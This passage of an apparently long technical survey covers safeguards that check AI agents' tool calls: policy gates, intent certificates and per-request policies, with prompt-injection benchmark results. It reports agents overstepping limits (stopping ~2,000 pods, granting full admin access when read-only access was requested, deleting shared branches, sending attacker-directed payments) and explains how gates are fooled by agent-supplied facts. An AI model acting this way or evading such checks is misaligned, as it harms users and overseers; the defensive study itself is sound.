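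Because the user said "my", who submitted each job was better evidence. Clusters normally record this, so the agent could have ruled out everyone else's jobs. If one running job remained, that was the target. If several remained, the agent could have checked whether the user had mentioned one earlier in the session and, if not, asked a specific question, such as whether the user meant the job that started at nine or the one from the night before. If none remained, the job had probably finished, and the agent should have said so.

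This check would still be needed with a better measure of name similarity. If the user's job had already finished, the closest remaining name would belong to a colleague's job, and it might score much higher than all the others. That name would then meet both conditions of the gate's rule.

An agent can also turn an inferred target into one that the user has named. Zhu and Wang use two authorisations for a request to find duplicate records and delete one that the user approves. The first allows the agent only to search and show the results. The gateway issues the second, which allows the deletion, after the user has picked a record.

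### Measures of scope

Once the checker has identified the target, it can work out how far the action reaches. The request alone often doesn't contain all the information needed to do this.

| Measure | What the request may leave out | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | How many files or rows match the filter | A count with the same filter |
| Amount | Fees, tax or the currency | A quote from the payment service |
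| Recipients | The members of a mailing list | The mail system's directory |
| Environment | Whether the account is for testing or live use | The credentials and the organisation's list of accounts |
| Duration | When a new permission or scheduled task ends | The service's default settings |
| Reversibility | Whether a backup exists and who has already copied the data | The backup system and the service's logs |

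The measures can differ widely for the same request. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs, and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The wide reach of these actions is clear from the number of objects. In another session, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. That was only one role, but it gave access to everything in the account, probably until somebody withdrew it.

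The agent may not take scope into account by itself. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models scenarios in which an agent was about to act, and changed one feature at a time, such as whether the computer it was about to shut down was running a video editor or an intensive care monitor. In one group of scenarios, there was no safe way to do exactly what the user had asked. The models compared acted unsafely in an average of 57% of these scenarios when the changed feature was how many people or objects the action affected, and 38% when it was how harmful the action's direct output was. The tested models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. Language models graded the responses, and their safety verdicts matched people's in 79% of a validation sample.

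Some effects reach objects that the request never touches. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents a system that repairs online services and estimates these effects from a map of which services depend on which. For an action a on service t, the estimate is

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three steps of t on the map. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action a degrades s. In a pilot study, services more than three steps away accounted for less than 2% of the damage.

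Suppose other teams' programs read the shared log storage. A little-used dashboard with a weight of 0.2 and a 50% chance of failing adds 0.10 to the total, while a busy payment service with a weight of 0.9 and a 10% chance of failing adds 0.09. The estimate is reliable only if the map and the probabilities are accurate. Traffic is also a poor measure of importance for something like an archive, which auditors may open only once a year.

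Reversibility depends on an action's consequences, not only on whether a command has an opposite. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file doesn't withdraw a version the agent has already released. It distinguishes effects that people can't repair at all from those they can reverse, pause or compensate for.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the affected files or records before any destructive action. This would make the log deletion much less serious, because the other teams could get their files back. But it would not undo anything that happened while the files were missing, such as a failed overnight report. *Parallax* acknowledges that it can't guarantee that effects outside the system will be reversed.

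### Measuring scope before acting

A checker can often get the numbers without making the change. There are four common ways to do this:

- **A dry run** lists what a command would affect. For `find`, this means replacing `-delete` with `-print`, which prints the names of the matching files.
- **A read-only count** uses the same filter as the planned change. Before a database deletes April's rows from `test_logs`, a `SELECT COUNT(*)` with the same `WHERE` clause returns their number.
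- **An infrastructure plan** compares a description of the desired cloud resources with the existing ones, and lists what the program would create, change or destroy. Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud resources, has a `plan` command for this purpose. A plan can reveal that a small change in settings would make Terraform destroy a database and create an empty one in its place.
- **A server-side draft** stores the proposed change without carrying it out. Zhu and Wang's gateway can hold a new record as a draft for review, but only if the record matches the user's request. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50 and the agent entered 2,350, the gateway should refuse the call or ask for clarification instead of creating a draft.

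The checker should run the preview itself or receive it directly from the service, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

A language model's prediction of an action's results is not a substitute for checking what the action would affect. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested how well 20 models predict what an action will do. They succeeded on 37% to 52% of items, depending on how much of the environment the action changed, although the test had few items with large changes.

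### When a preview misleads

A preview is accurate only if it selects objects the same way the real command does. GNU's manual recommends testing a `find` command with `-print` first, but adding `-delete` changes the order in which `find` visits folders. This disables `-prune`, which makes `find` skip a folder, so a preview that uses `-prune` doesn't show what the same command would do with `-delete`. If `-delete` comes before the conditions, `find` tries to delete everything below the starting folder.

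Previews also tend to leave out indirect effects. A count of database rows doesn't include rows that a trigger would delete in another table, and a list of log files doesn't show which programs read them. Local tests can likewise miss the indirect effects of a software change. *Software World Models* (2026) describes a setting in which each change keeps the code and tests in its own project consistent, so the local tests always pass, but tests of components that depend on that project don't run by default.

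Files and permissions can also change between the preview and the action, which is a reason to tie an approval to the exact objects in the preview. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that finds the real object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches the same object when it runs.

An accurate preview can still be useless to its reader. Nobody will read 12,000 file names, so a summary by owner and month would be much more informative.

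### The 340 files and the 12,000

In the log example, such a summary would separate the two mistakes:

| | Last modified in April | Older than 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own test logs | 340 | 2,900 |
| All logs in the shared storage | 1,500 | 12,000 |

The user's request covers the 340 files. If the agent corrected only the target, by replacing the link with the team's own folder, the command would still select 2,900 files. If it corrected only the dates, the command would select 1,500 files, most of which belong to other teams.

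The age limit also excludes files that the user wanted deleted. According to GNU's manual, `find` counts a file's age in 24-hour periods and rounds down, so `-mtime +30` selects files that are at least 31 days old. If the command runs at noon on 12 May, it selects files last modified up to noon on 11 April. Suppose that about 120 of the 340 files the user asked the agent to delete are that old. The command would delete those and leave the other 220. It would also delete about 11,880 files that the user never mentioned.

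The total of 12,000 is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The owners' names in the summary show that the target is wrong, and the months show that the scope is wrong. A total near 340 wouldn't prove that the command was right either, because another team's folder could contain about as many old logs.

### What Claude Code's reviewer now sees

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code originally received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which often don't contain the facts it needs. One of two additions Anthropic described in August 2026 gives the reviewer the repository's current status before a git command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`. The command is harmless if there are no uncommitted changes, but could destroy a day's work if there are.

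Before the agent pushes code to a server or opens a pull request (a proposal to merge code), the reviewer also learns whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A push that may be routine for the team's private repository could leak the company's code if it went to a public one. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but users can add others.

Anthropic made these changes, together with new rules on handling data, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples. Across all the attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The extra context probably helped, but Anthropic doesn't report its effect separately from that of the new rules.

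Both additions apply to git, and Anthropic describes no similar lookup for the owner of a cluster job. When a user asks the agent to "cancel my job", the reviewer has a default rule against modifying jobs that the agent didn't create. That rule covers the user's own job as well as a colleague's, so the reviewer can't use it to tell whether the agent has found the right one.

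## Checking the action against written rules

Once a checker has an action record with a resolved target and a measured scope, it can compare the record with rules written in advance. A **policy gate** is the component that makes this comparison and returns allow, ask or deny.

Suppose the developer's company lets agents delete files only inside the project folder, `/srv/app`, and requires a person's approval for any deletion of more than 500 files. For a gate, the rules could look like this:

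```
deny   if the action is delete and the target is outside /srv/app
ask    if the action is delete and the count is above 500
allow  if the action is delete
deny   everything else
```

If `test-logs` is an ordinary folder in the project and holds 340 logs from April, the gate allows the deletion.

### From tool call to decision

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gate as a single function:

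authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its name, arguments and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. Π is the policy for this kind of action. The function returns a decision D, which is allow, deny or escalate (Uchibeke's word for ask), and a log entry L. It must have five properties:

- Determinism: the same inputs always produce the same decision, so no language model takes part.
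- Completeness: every valid input produces a decision.
- Failing closed: the decision is deny if the passport is invalid or the policy is unavailable.
- Non-bypassability: the tool cannot run unless the decision is allow.
- Auditability: every decision leaves a signed log entry.

The algorithm stops at the first step that produces a decision:

1. Deny if the passport is not active.
2. Deny if the passport doesn't list the capability that the call needs.
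3. Look up the policy for that capability, and deny if there is none.
4. Deny if nobody has verified the agent's identity as thoroughly as the policy demands.
5. Go through the policy's rules, each of which describes a reason for refusal, and deny if one applies.
6. Escalate if the passport says that approval is required. Otherwise allow.

The rules may contain only comparisons and tests of whether a value is on a list. Because they have no loops or recursion, the evaluation always finishes. A typical policy has only three to eight rules. The algorithm doesn't ensure that every tool call goes through the gate. Uchibeke assumes that the agent's software calls the gate before each one, which is the condition Anderson set for a reference monitor.

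The company's rule doesn't quite fit this algorithm because escalation depends on a setting in the passport, not on the call. The gate could block every deletion of more than 500 files or escalate every deletion, but it couldn't escalate only the large ones. The reference implementation doesn't support escalation yet.

Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops this implementation, tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, while none of 879 succeeded under the strictest policy. But Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as having "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, which would block all transfers. Another passage says the same policy permits transfers to listed recipients. The contest shows that persuading the model didn't get past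 the gate, but not how well the gate separates legitimate transfers from fraudulent ones.

### When rules conflict or none applies

A request to delete 2,900 files inside `/srv/app` matches both the "ask" rule and the "allow" rule, so the gate needs an order of precedence. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, while Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow. Both methods give the same decision when the same rules match, and the order in which people wrote the rules doesn't matter. However, exceptions are awkward. If the company wants agents to clean one folder outside the project, it has to rewrite the prohibition, because an "allow" rule can't override it.

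*Agenra* also lets a matching deny rule override a matching allow rule. It keeps two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and a call needs permission from both. If the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the gate refuses the second email.

When no rule matches a request, denying it by default will block some legitimate work, while allowing it will let some harm through. *Agenra* denies such requests. Uchibeke's gate denies a request when a capability or a policy is missing, but once it has found the policy, it allows anything that no rule refuses. Its sample refund policy checks the amount, the currency and the reason code, so that policy alone wouldn't stop a refund to the wrong person.

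*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a gate that allows a call unless a rule blocks it. In a test with a simulated shop, the agent still broke the shop's policy 40 times with the gate in place. Of these violations, 21 fell under two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules.

A missing fact can have the same effect as a missing rule. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition is true, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition is true. If the gate doesn't know whether the condition is true, the prohibition lets the call through and the precondition stops it. The company's rules have this weakness. If the file count fails, "above 500" isn't known to be true, the "ask" rule doesn't apply, and the gate allows the deletion. Safer wording would be:

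```
deny   if the action is delete and the target is not known to be inside /srv/app
ask    if the action is delete and the count is not known to be 500 or less
```

### Rules about arguments

The simplest rules name a tool and limit its arguments. In the log example, a rule could allow `delete_files` only if `folder` is `/srv/app/test-logs` and both dates are in April. Progent, a 2025 system, uses such rules. A person can write them, or a language model can write them from the user's request and update them as the task proceeds. A *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks whether rules overlap and whether an update widens the agent's permissions. According to Zhou and Zhang, widening them requires approval. The system then checks each call without a language model.

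Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. Yu and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent, in none with hand-written rules, and in 1.0% with rules written by a model. The model's rules reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 79.4% to 76.3%.

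Yu and colleagues then ran Progent themselves on the banking tasks, with gemma-4-26B, a mid-sized open model, as both the agent and the author of the rules:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules from a model | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 banking tasks, and the difference between the two gates in the last column isn't statistically significant. AgentDojo has no written policy for NOMOS to enforce, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after seeing how it affected tasks without attacks.

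Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without stating the account number. A rule based on that request couldn't specify the recipient, so the attacker's account number passed. NOMOS had a general rule that the agent may pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. This rule blocked the attacker, but it also blocked one of the legitimate payments, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

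### Rules about history and budgets

A limit of 500 files per call doesn't prevent an agent from deleting 2,900 files in six calls. To prevent this, a gate has to keep a record of earlier calls, as ceLLMate does for its spending limits. Uchibeke acknowledges that the gate in *Before the Tool Call* evaluates each call separately.

In *Agenra*, the application's developer writes the policy before the task begins, and every permission has a quota. The gate reduces the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, since a failed call may still have had an effect. In the main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report once. If the mail server reports an error, the agent can't try again without new permission.

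What counts as one unit depends on the tool. A message to two recipients uses two units. By the same rule, a tool that takes a list of files to delete would use one unit per file, so a quota of 500 would limit it to 500 files in total across all calls. But `delete_files` takes a folder and two dates, so each call would use one unit however many files it deleted, and a quota of 500 would permit 500 calls.

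Budgets also make policies harder to change. Suppose a task may delete A once and B once, and the permission for B comes first in the list. A developer then widens that permission to cover either object. The gate uses the first matching permission with quota left, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, which is legitimate, but it can delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

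Agenra's core is written in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving properties of them. The core includes a check for policy changes of this kind, which looks for a proof that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed will still work under the new one. On 51 policy changes written for the test, the check approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. These figures measure whether legitimate work survives a change, not whether the gate stops attacks. For example, raising the quota for sending the report to two preserves all existing work but allows a second copy to go out.

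Rules can also require that an argument came from a particular earlier step. An early version of the report policy required only that the text sent to Alice was public, so the agent could have sent her unrelated public text. A new rule required the text to come from the step that extracts the report's public fields. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through that step first, so another rule was needed to prevent this. The proofs about Agenra's core held for all three versions of the policy.

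### Rules compiled from a written policy

Many organisations already have their rules in ordinary prose. NOMOS uses a language model to turn each clause into a rule that pairs a condition with the tools it applies to. The conditions come from a fixed list that people prepare, with 34 conditions for the three simulated businesses in the tests. The model does the conversion five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the results. The gate then applies these rules without a model, taking a few millionths of a second per decision.

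Many of the model's rules could not have worked. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. NOMOS detects such faults by comparing each rule with the tools' definitions. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. After it merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate experiment without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

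A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. For a telecoms company, the model read "check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" as a ban on payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Another mistake got through, and the gate refused some cabin changes for basic economy passengers. The airline's policy allows those changes, although it doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights.

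The main test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. Yu and colleagues checked the agent's changes to bookings and orders against a separate set of hand-written rules.

| Business | Changes that broke a rule, no gate | Changes that broke a rule, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Shop | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

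Many of the violations without a gate were second changes made after the customer had said yes once. If one yes can cover a whole batch of announced changes, the airline figure without a gate falls to 36.8%, and the gate is still a large improvement.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, aim for a stronger guarantee. The user states a rule in ordinary language, and a language model writes a Python function that enforces it, together with a formal contract for the function. VeriGuard asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses the most plausible reading if nobody is available. It then tests the function, and a program called Nagini tries to prove that it satisfies the contract:

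{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

For the company's rule, the contract could state that whenever the function returns "allow", the target is inside the project and the count is at most 500. But the model writes both the function and the contract, so both could contain the same mistake. If both treated everything in `/srv` as part of the project, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the contract.

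VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten settings. The agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 42.1% without a defence. A simpler defence, in which a model judged directly whether the agent was complying with the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. The formal proofs probably don't explain VeriGuard's advantage, because when Miculicich and colleagues added its components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof.

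### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a rule covers every input the rule might receive, but it doesn't establish that an input is true. The original four rules for the log example are simple enough to prove that they never allow a deletion when the recorded target is outside `/srv/app` or the recorded count is above 500. The decision still depends on how the gate obtained those two facts:

| Request | Recorded target | Recorded count | Decision |
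|---|---|---|---|
| April's logs, ordinary folder | Inside the project | 340, from a lookup | Allow |
| April's logs, folder is a link to shared storage | Outside the project | 1,500, from a lookup | Deny |
| Logs older than 30 days, ordinary folder | Inside the project | 2,900, from a lookup | Ask |
| Logs older than 30 days, ordinary folder | Inside the project | 340, from the agent's message | Allow |

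The first two requests can have identical text, and the decision changes only because the gate follows the link. The last two are the same request for the same files. In the last row, the agent states that it will delete "about 340 files", perhaps because it counted April's logs and then used the wrong filter. The gate relies on that figure, applies its rules correctly, and allows the agent to delete 2,900 files without asking anyone.

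VeriGuard's verified function can receive wrong facts, because a language model fills in its arguments at run time from the agent's input, its output and any available context. The model is flexible enough to find a recipient's address in a paragraph of text, but it could also misread the text, repeat a false statement by the agent, or follow an instruction that an attacker planted there. The proof that the function decides correctly doesn't cover whether its arguments are true.

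*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower role. It describes each call with a fixed set of records, each with a short list of possible values. Ordinary code fills in some of them, such as whether the task permits the tool. A model fills in those that require understanding text, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source. The rules then combine these values without a model.

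A model also drafts ActGov's rules, using the tools' specifications, examples of normal tasks and attacks that earlier versions missed. Before anyone deploys the rules, a solver called Z3 looks for a counterexample to each safety requirement:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Z3 looks for record values r that would make the policy P produce a decision v that the safety requirement A forbids. In the log example, A could be "never allow a deletion whose target isn't known to be inside the project". If the policy treated an unknown target as safe, Z3 would find that case. Z3 can't detect when the model labels an attacker's folder as one the user named, because that label is a permitted value even though it is false. The short list of values prevents the model from making up a justification, but one wrong label is enough to change the decision.

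NOMOS uses no model here. Its gate accepts facts only from the fields of real tool results and from what the user wrote, and ignores the agent's statements. An injected claim that the user has approved a transfer therefore has no effect. In the banking test, the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of 288 runs with the standard attack, and the gate blocked every attempt.

These facts can still be too weak to decide whether a request should run. NOMOS treats any payment to a known account as requested by the user. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to send money to somebody in the transaction history, and the gate allowed it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250, including $40,000 sent during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Tool results can also contain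 data from an attacker, and Yu and colleagues did not test attacks that alter the fields the gate reads.

In the log example, a gate like NOMOS would ignore the agent's claim of "about 340 files". But if the agent had called a tool that counts April's logs, 340 would be a real tool result, and the gate might use it as the count for the deletion of everything older than 30 days. The gate can avoid this error by counting the files itself with the same filter as the deletion.

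| Source of the facts | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads free text (VeriGuard) | Can use almost any information | The model misreads it, or an attacker influences it |
| A model chooses from fixed values (ActGov) | Fewer possible errors | One wrong value can change the decision |
| Tool results and the user's words (NOMOS) | The agent can't supply its own evidence | The fact may be true but concern something else |
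| A lookup the developer has designated (Agenra) | Fixed in advance, down to the field | The developer chooses the wrong source, or the source is wrong |

The gate can best check targets and file counts by looking them up in the file system, which doesn't require a model. A model is harder to avoid when a rule depends on meaning, such as whether a message contains confidential information. A sensible policy would treat the model's judgement as a reason to ask or deny, but not as enough on its own to allow a serious action.

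### Legitimate tasks that no rule foresaw

A common objection to written rules is that nobody can anticipate everything an agent may legitimately need to do. The test results support it. Zhang and colleagues developed one set of rules on AgentDojo and another on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to find its targets in outside content. They then used each set on both benchmarks, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

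| Benchmark | Tasks completed, no gate | Rules from the same benchmark | Rules from the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |
| AgentDyn | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |

With the unfamiliar rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent could do very little work. NOMOS has the same problem. On some AgentDojo tasks, the gate can't distinguish legitimate work from an attack, because the agent has to act on a target it found by reading. In the worst-affected group, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 76 percentage points.

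One reply is to write rules for each task, as Progent does. This helps when the request contains the necessary details, but the two bill payments show what happens when it doesn't. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent with Progent completed 81.6% of the AgentDojo tasks without attacks, more than with ActGov, but only 21.7% of the AgentDyn tasks. (ActGov had an advantage in this comparison, because its developers had refined its rules on attack cases from the same benchmarks.)

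A refusal also doesn't have to end the task. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a forbidden action. When VeriGuard stopped the whole task, the agent completed nothing. When it blocked only the tool call, without an explanation, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. Completion rose to 63.3% when VeriGuard also told the agent which rule it had broken. Explaining without blocking was not enough, since 11.9% of attacks then succeeded.

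The other reply is to escalate the request, which is useful only if someone is there to answer. Yu and colleagues' first banking policy required a separate confirmation from the user, but AgentDojo's simulated users give one instruction and send nothing after it. The rule could only block work, so Yu and colleagues removed it. Benchmarks whose users can't reply make a check that asks for confirmation look worse than it would be in practice.

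In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can reply, so after a refusal the agent could ask the customer and try again. Missing confirmations caused 61% of the gate's 226 refusals in the airline test. The agent completed 39.2% of its tasks without the gate and 47.6% with it. That difference could be due to chance, but the share of tasks it completed three times out of three rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, which was statistically significant.

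A gate's designer still has to decide which refusals a person may override, and whether that person has the authority to do so. In the log example, the company could change its last rule from "deny everything else" to "ask about everything else", so that the developer could approve an unforeseen task that would otherwise fail. The rule against deleting files outside `/srv/app` should remain a denial, because the developer has no authority to let an agent delete other teams' logs.

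## Checking the action against what the user asked for

The company's rules let an agent delete up to 500 files at a time in `/srv/app` without asking anyone. The agent may delete either the team's March logs or its April logs, because the people who wrote the rules couldn't know what a user would ask for on 12 May. To find out which logs the user wants deleted, a checker has to compare the action with the user's own words, which usually state a goal and leave the steps to the agent.

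### Relevance and consent

When a user asked Anthropic's agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Every step served the user's goal, but the user hadn't consented to the command. The agent had decided for itself that "clean up" meant delete, that its pattern for selecting branches matched what the user meant by "old", and that the request covered the server as well as the user's own machine.

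The same command would have been authorised if the user had written "delete every branch on the server that nobody has changed since January" and the pattern had selected exactly those branches. A checker therefore can't tell from the command alone whether the user consented to it.

In such cases, Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. Applying this rule to every step would stop almost all work, since users seldom name the files an agent has to read or the tests it has to run. Auto mode therefore lets many low-risk actions skip the reviewer. Anthropic's reasons for blocking the branch deletion included that the request was vague and that the deletion was irreversible. The same request would justify listing the branches, because a wrong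 guess there would do no damage.

A system can check for consent by deriving limits from the user's request before the agent starts work, or by having a second model review each action as the agent proposes it.

### Conseca: a new policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that nobody can write rules in advance for every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. Whether an agent should delete an email, for example, depends on what the email contains, what the user is trying to do, and whether the account is for work or personal use. In their system, Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request.

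The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and *trusted context*, meaning facts the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype, these included the date, the user's name, email addresses, and the names of files and folders. The model doesn't see the contents of emails or files, so text planted there can't influence the policy.

For each operation, the policy states whether the agent may use it in this task, what its arguments must look like, and why. In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting emails, since the task doesn't involve deletion. It allows the agent to send an email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at `work.com` and the subject contains the word "urgent". Ordinary code checks each call against the policy. If a call fails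 the check, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

Developers can ask users to approve the policy before the task begins, but the reason stated for a rule may not match what the rule allows. In Alice's policy, the reason limits recipients to users on the work email list, while the rule allows any address at `work.com`. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to find such differences.

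They tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Stopped inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is weak evidence because the experiment behind it used a single planted email. The email contained an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails and so had in effect consented to instructions from anyone who could send one.

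### DRIFT: a plan and a checklist

In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a plan before the agent reads any outside content. The plan is the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of the arguments each call needs and where their values should come from. Suppose a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, and planted text tells the agent to book one from London to New York. The sequence of calls would still match the plan, because both bookings use the same tool, but the cities wouldn't match the checklist.

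For the log request, the plan might contain one call to `delete_files`, with the test-log folder and the first and last days of April as its arguments. A call to delete the build logs would fail this check, even though it passed every step of schema validation.

Before the agent stores a tool result, DRIFT also removes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request. This covers attacks that don't change any tool call, such as planted text that tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer.

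DRIFT reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues report that the agent also completed more tasks with DRIFT than with CaMeL, which tracks where values come from. They attribute CaMeL's lower score to its fixed plan, which the agent can't adapt when it learns something new.

### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang's gateway, which lets an agent delete `rec-123` but not `rec-124`, records the limits of a request in an *intent certificate*. The gateway derives the certificate only from the user's own message, not from attachments, web pages or earlier replies by the agent. The certificate's main fields are:

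- the permitted classes of action, such as read, create, delete or export
- the resources and dates that the request covers
- the largest permitted effect, such as a number of records or an amount
- a confidence score for this interpretation
- the kind of review that the action needs
- the time when the certificate expires.

The gateway hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover and compares the arguments of every remaining call with its limits. Deletions get a narrow set of targets and can't use wildcards, so the log request would probably need a list of files from a lookup. A certificate can reduce the agent's permissions but never extend them:

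P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

Here u is the user's request and a is the application the agent works through. The symbol ⪯ means that the permissions for this request are no broader than those the application already has. This holds even if the certificate is wrong, but a certificate that is too broad can still allow something the user never asked for.

In tests, three open models had the most difficulty getting the limits right. They identified the class of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the resources in only 18% to 58%. In the log example, a model with these weaknesses would usually recognise a deletion but often get the folder or the month wrong.

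Zhu and Wang also ran the whole system on synthetic tasks. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the agent completed no unsafe action, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe proposals as drafts for review. In 24 of the 40, the limits on the new record were missing or too weak, so the agent could draft a record with a larger amount than the user requested. The absence of unsafe actions doesn't show that the certificates work, because the underlying gateway already turns risky actions into drafts, and the study included no comparable run without certificates.

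The system also prevented useful work. In 108 trials with harmless requests, the agent never completed the task without a review. It produced a draft in 36 trials and an invalid call in 67. Zhu and Wang calculated from these results that stricter limits would have made the gateway reject all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have reduced the number of harmless drafts from 36 to 15.

### Matching tools to tasks

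*Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a tool suits the user's task. One model call reads the conversation and summarises what the user wants. A second call receives this summary with the tool's name and description, and answers yes or no. If a user wants to remove a mistaken link between two issues in a bug tracker, a tool that removes links should pass, and one that reads the comments on an unrelated page should fail.

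The Cisco researchers tested four models on single requests and on longer simulated conversations. In the table, a miss is an irrelevant tool the model allowed, and a false block is a relevant one it refused.

| Model | Single request: misses | Single request: false blocks | Conversation: misses | Conversation: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 2% | 13% | 5% |
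| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 7% |

El Helou and colleagues attribute the higher miss rates to the difficulty of working out what a user wants from a long conversation. Another cause may be that, in the conversations with irrelevant tools, the simulated agent had secret instructions to use one while appearing helpful. The model that summarized the task read the agent's messages as well as the user's, so the agent could influence the summary.

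Even a perfect matcher of this kind would test only whether a tool is relevant to the request. It doesn't check the call's arguments, so if the user asked to clean up old branches, it would approve a tool that deletes branches no matter which ones the agent had selected. It could also block a tool that looks irrelevant but that the agent needs for an earlier step. El Helou and colleagues conclude that such checks aren't yet enough on their own when the stakes are high and the agent works for a long time without supervision.

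### Vague requests and changed plans

Limits that a system derives in advance are only as precise as the request. Conseca's model has to infer what the user would find appropriate, and the prototype can't ask the user. Zhu and Wang's gateway asks the user to clarify if the certificate's confidence score is low, and allows only a draft or a preview if it is medium. The agent can act immediately only if confidence is high and the risk is low. But the score comes from the same component that interpreted the request, so a wrong interpretation may still score high. One tested model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked 86% of high-risk requests as suitable for immediate execution. The gateway overrides such labels for high-risk tools.

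Some requests can't be made precise until the agent has read other material. If a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the right actions depend on an email that Conseca's policy model isn't allowed to see. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider this a fundamental limitation. Showing the model the email would produce a better policy but would also let the email's author influence that policy.

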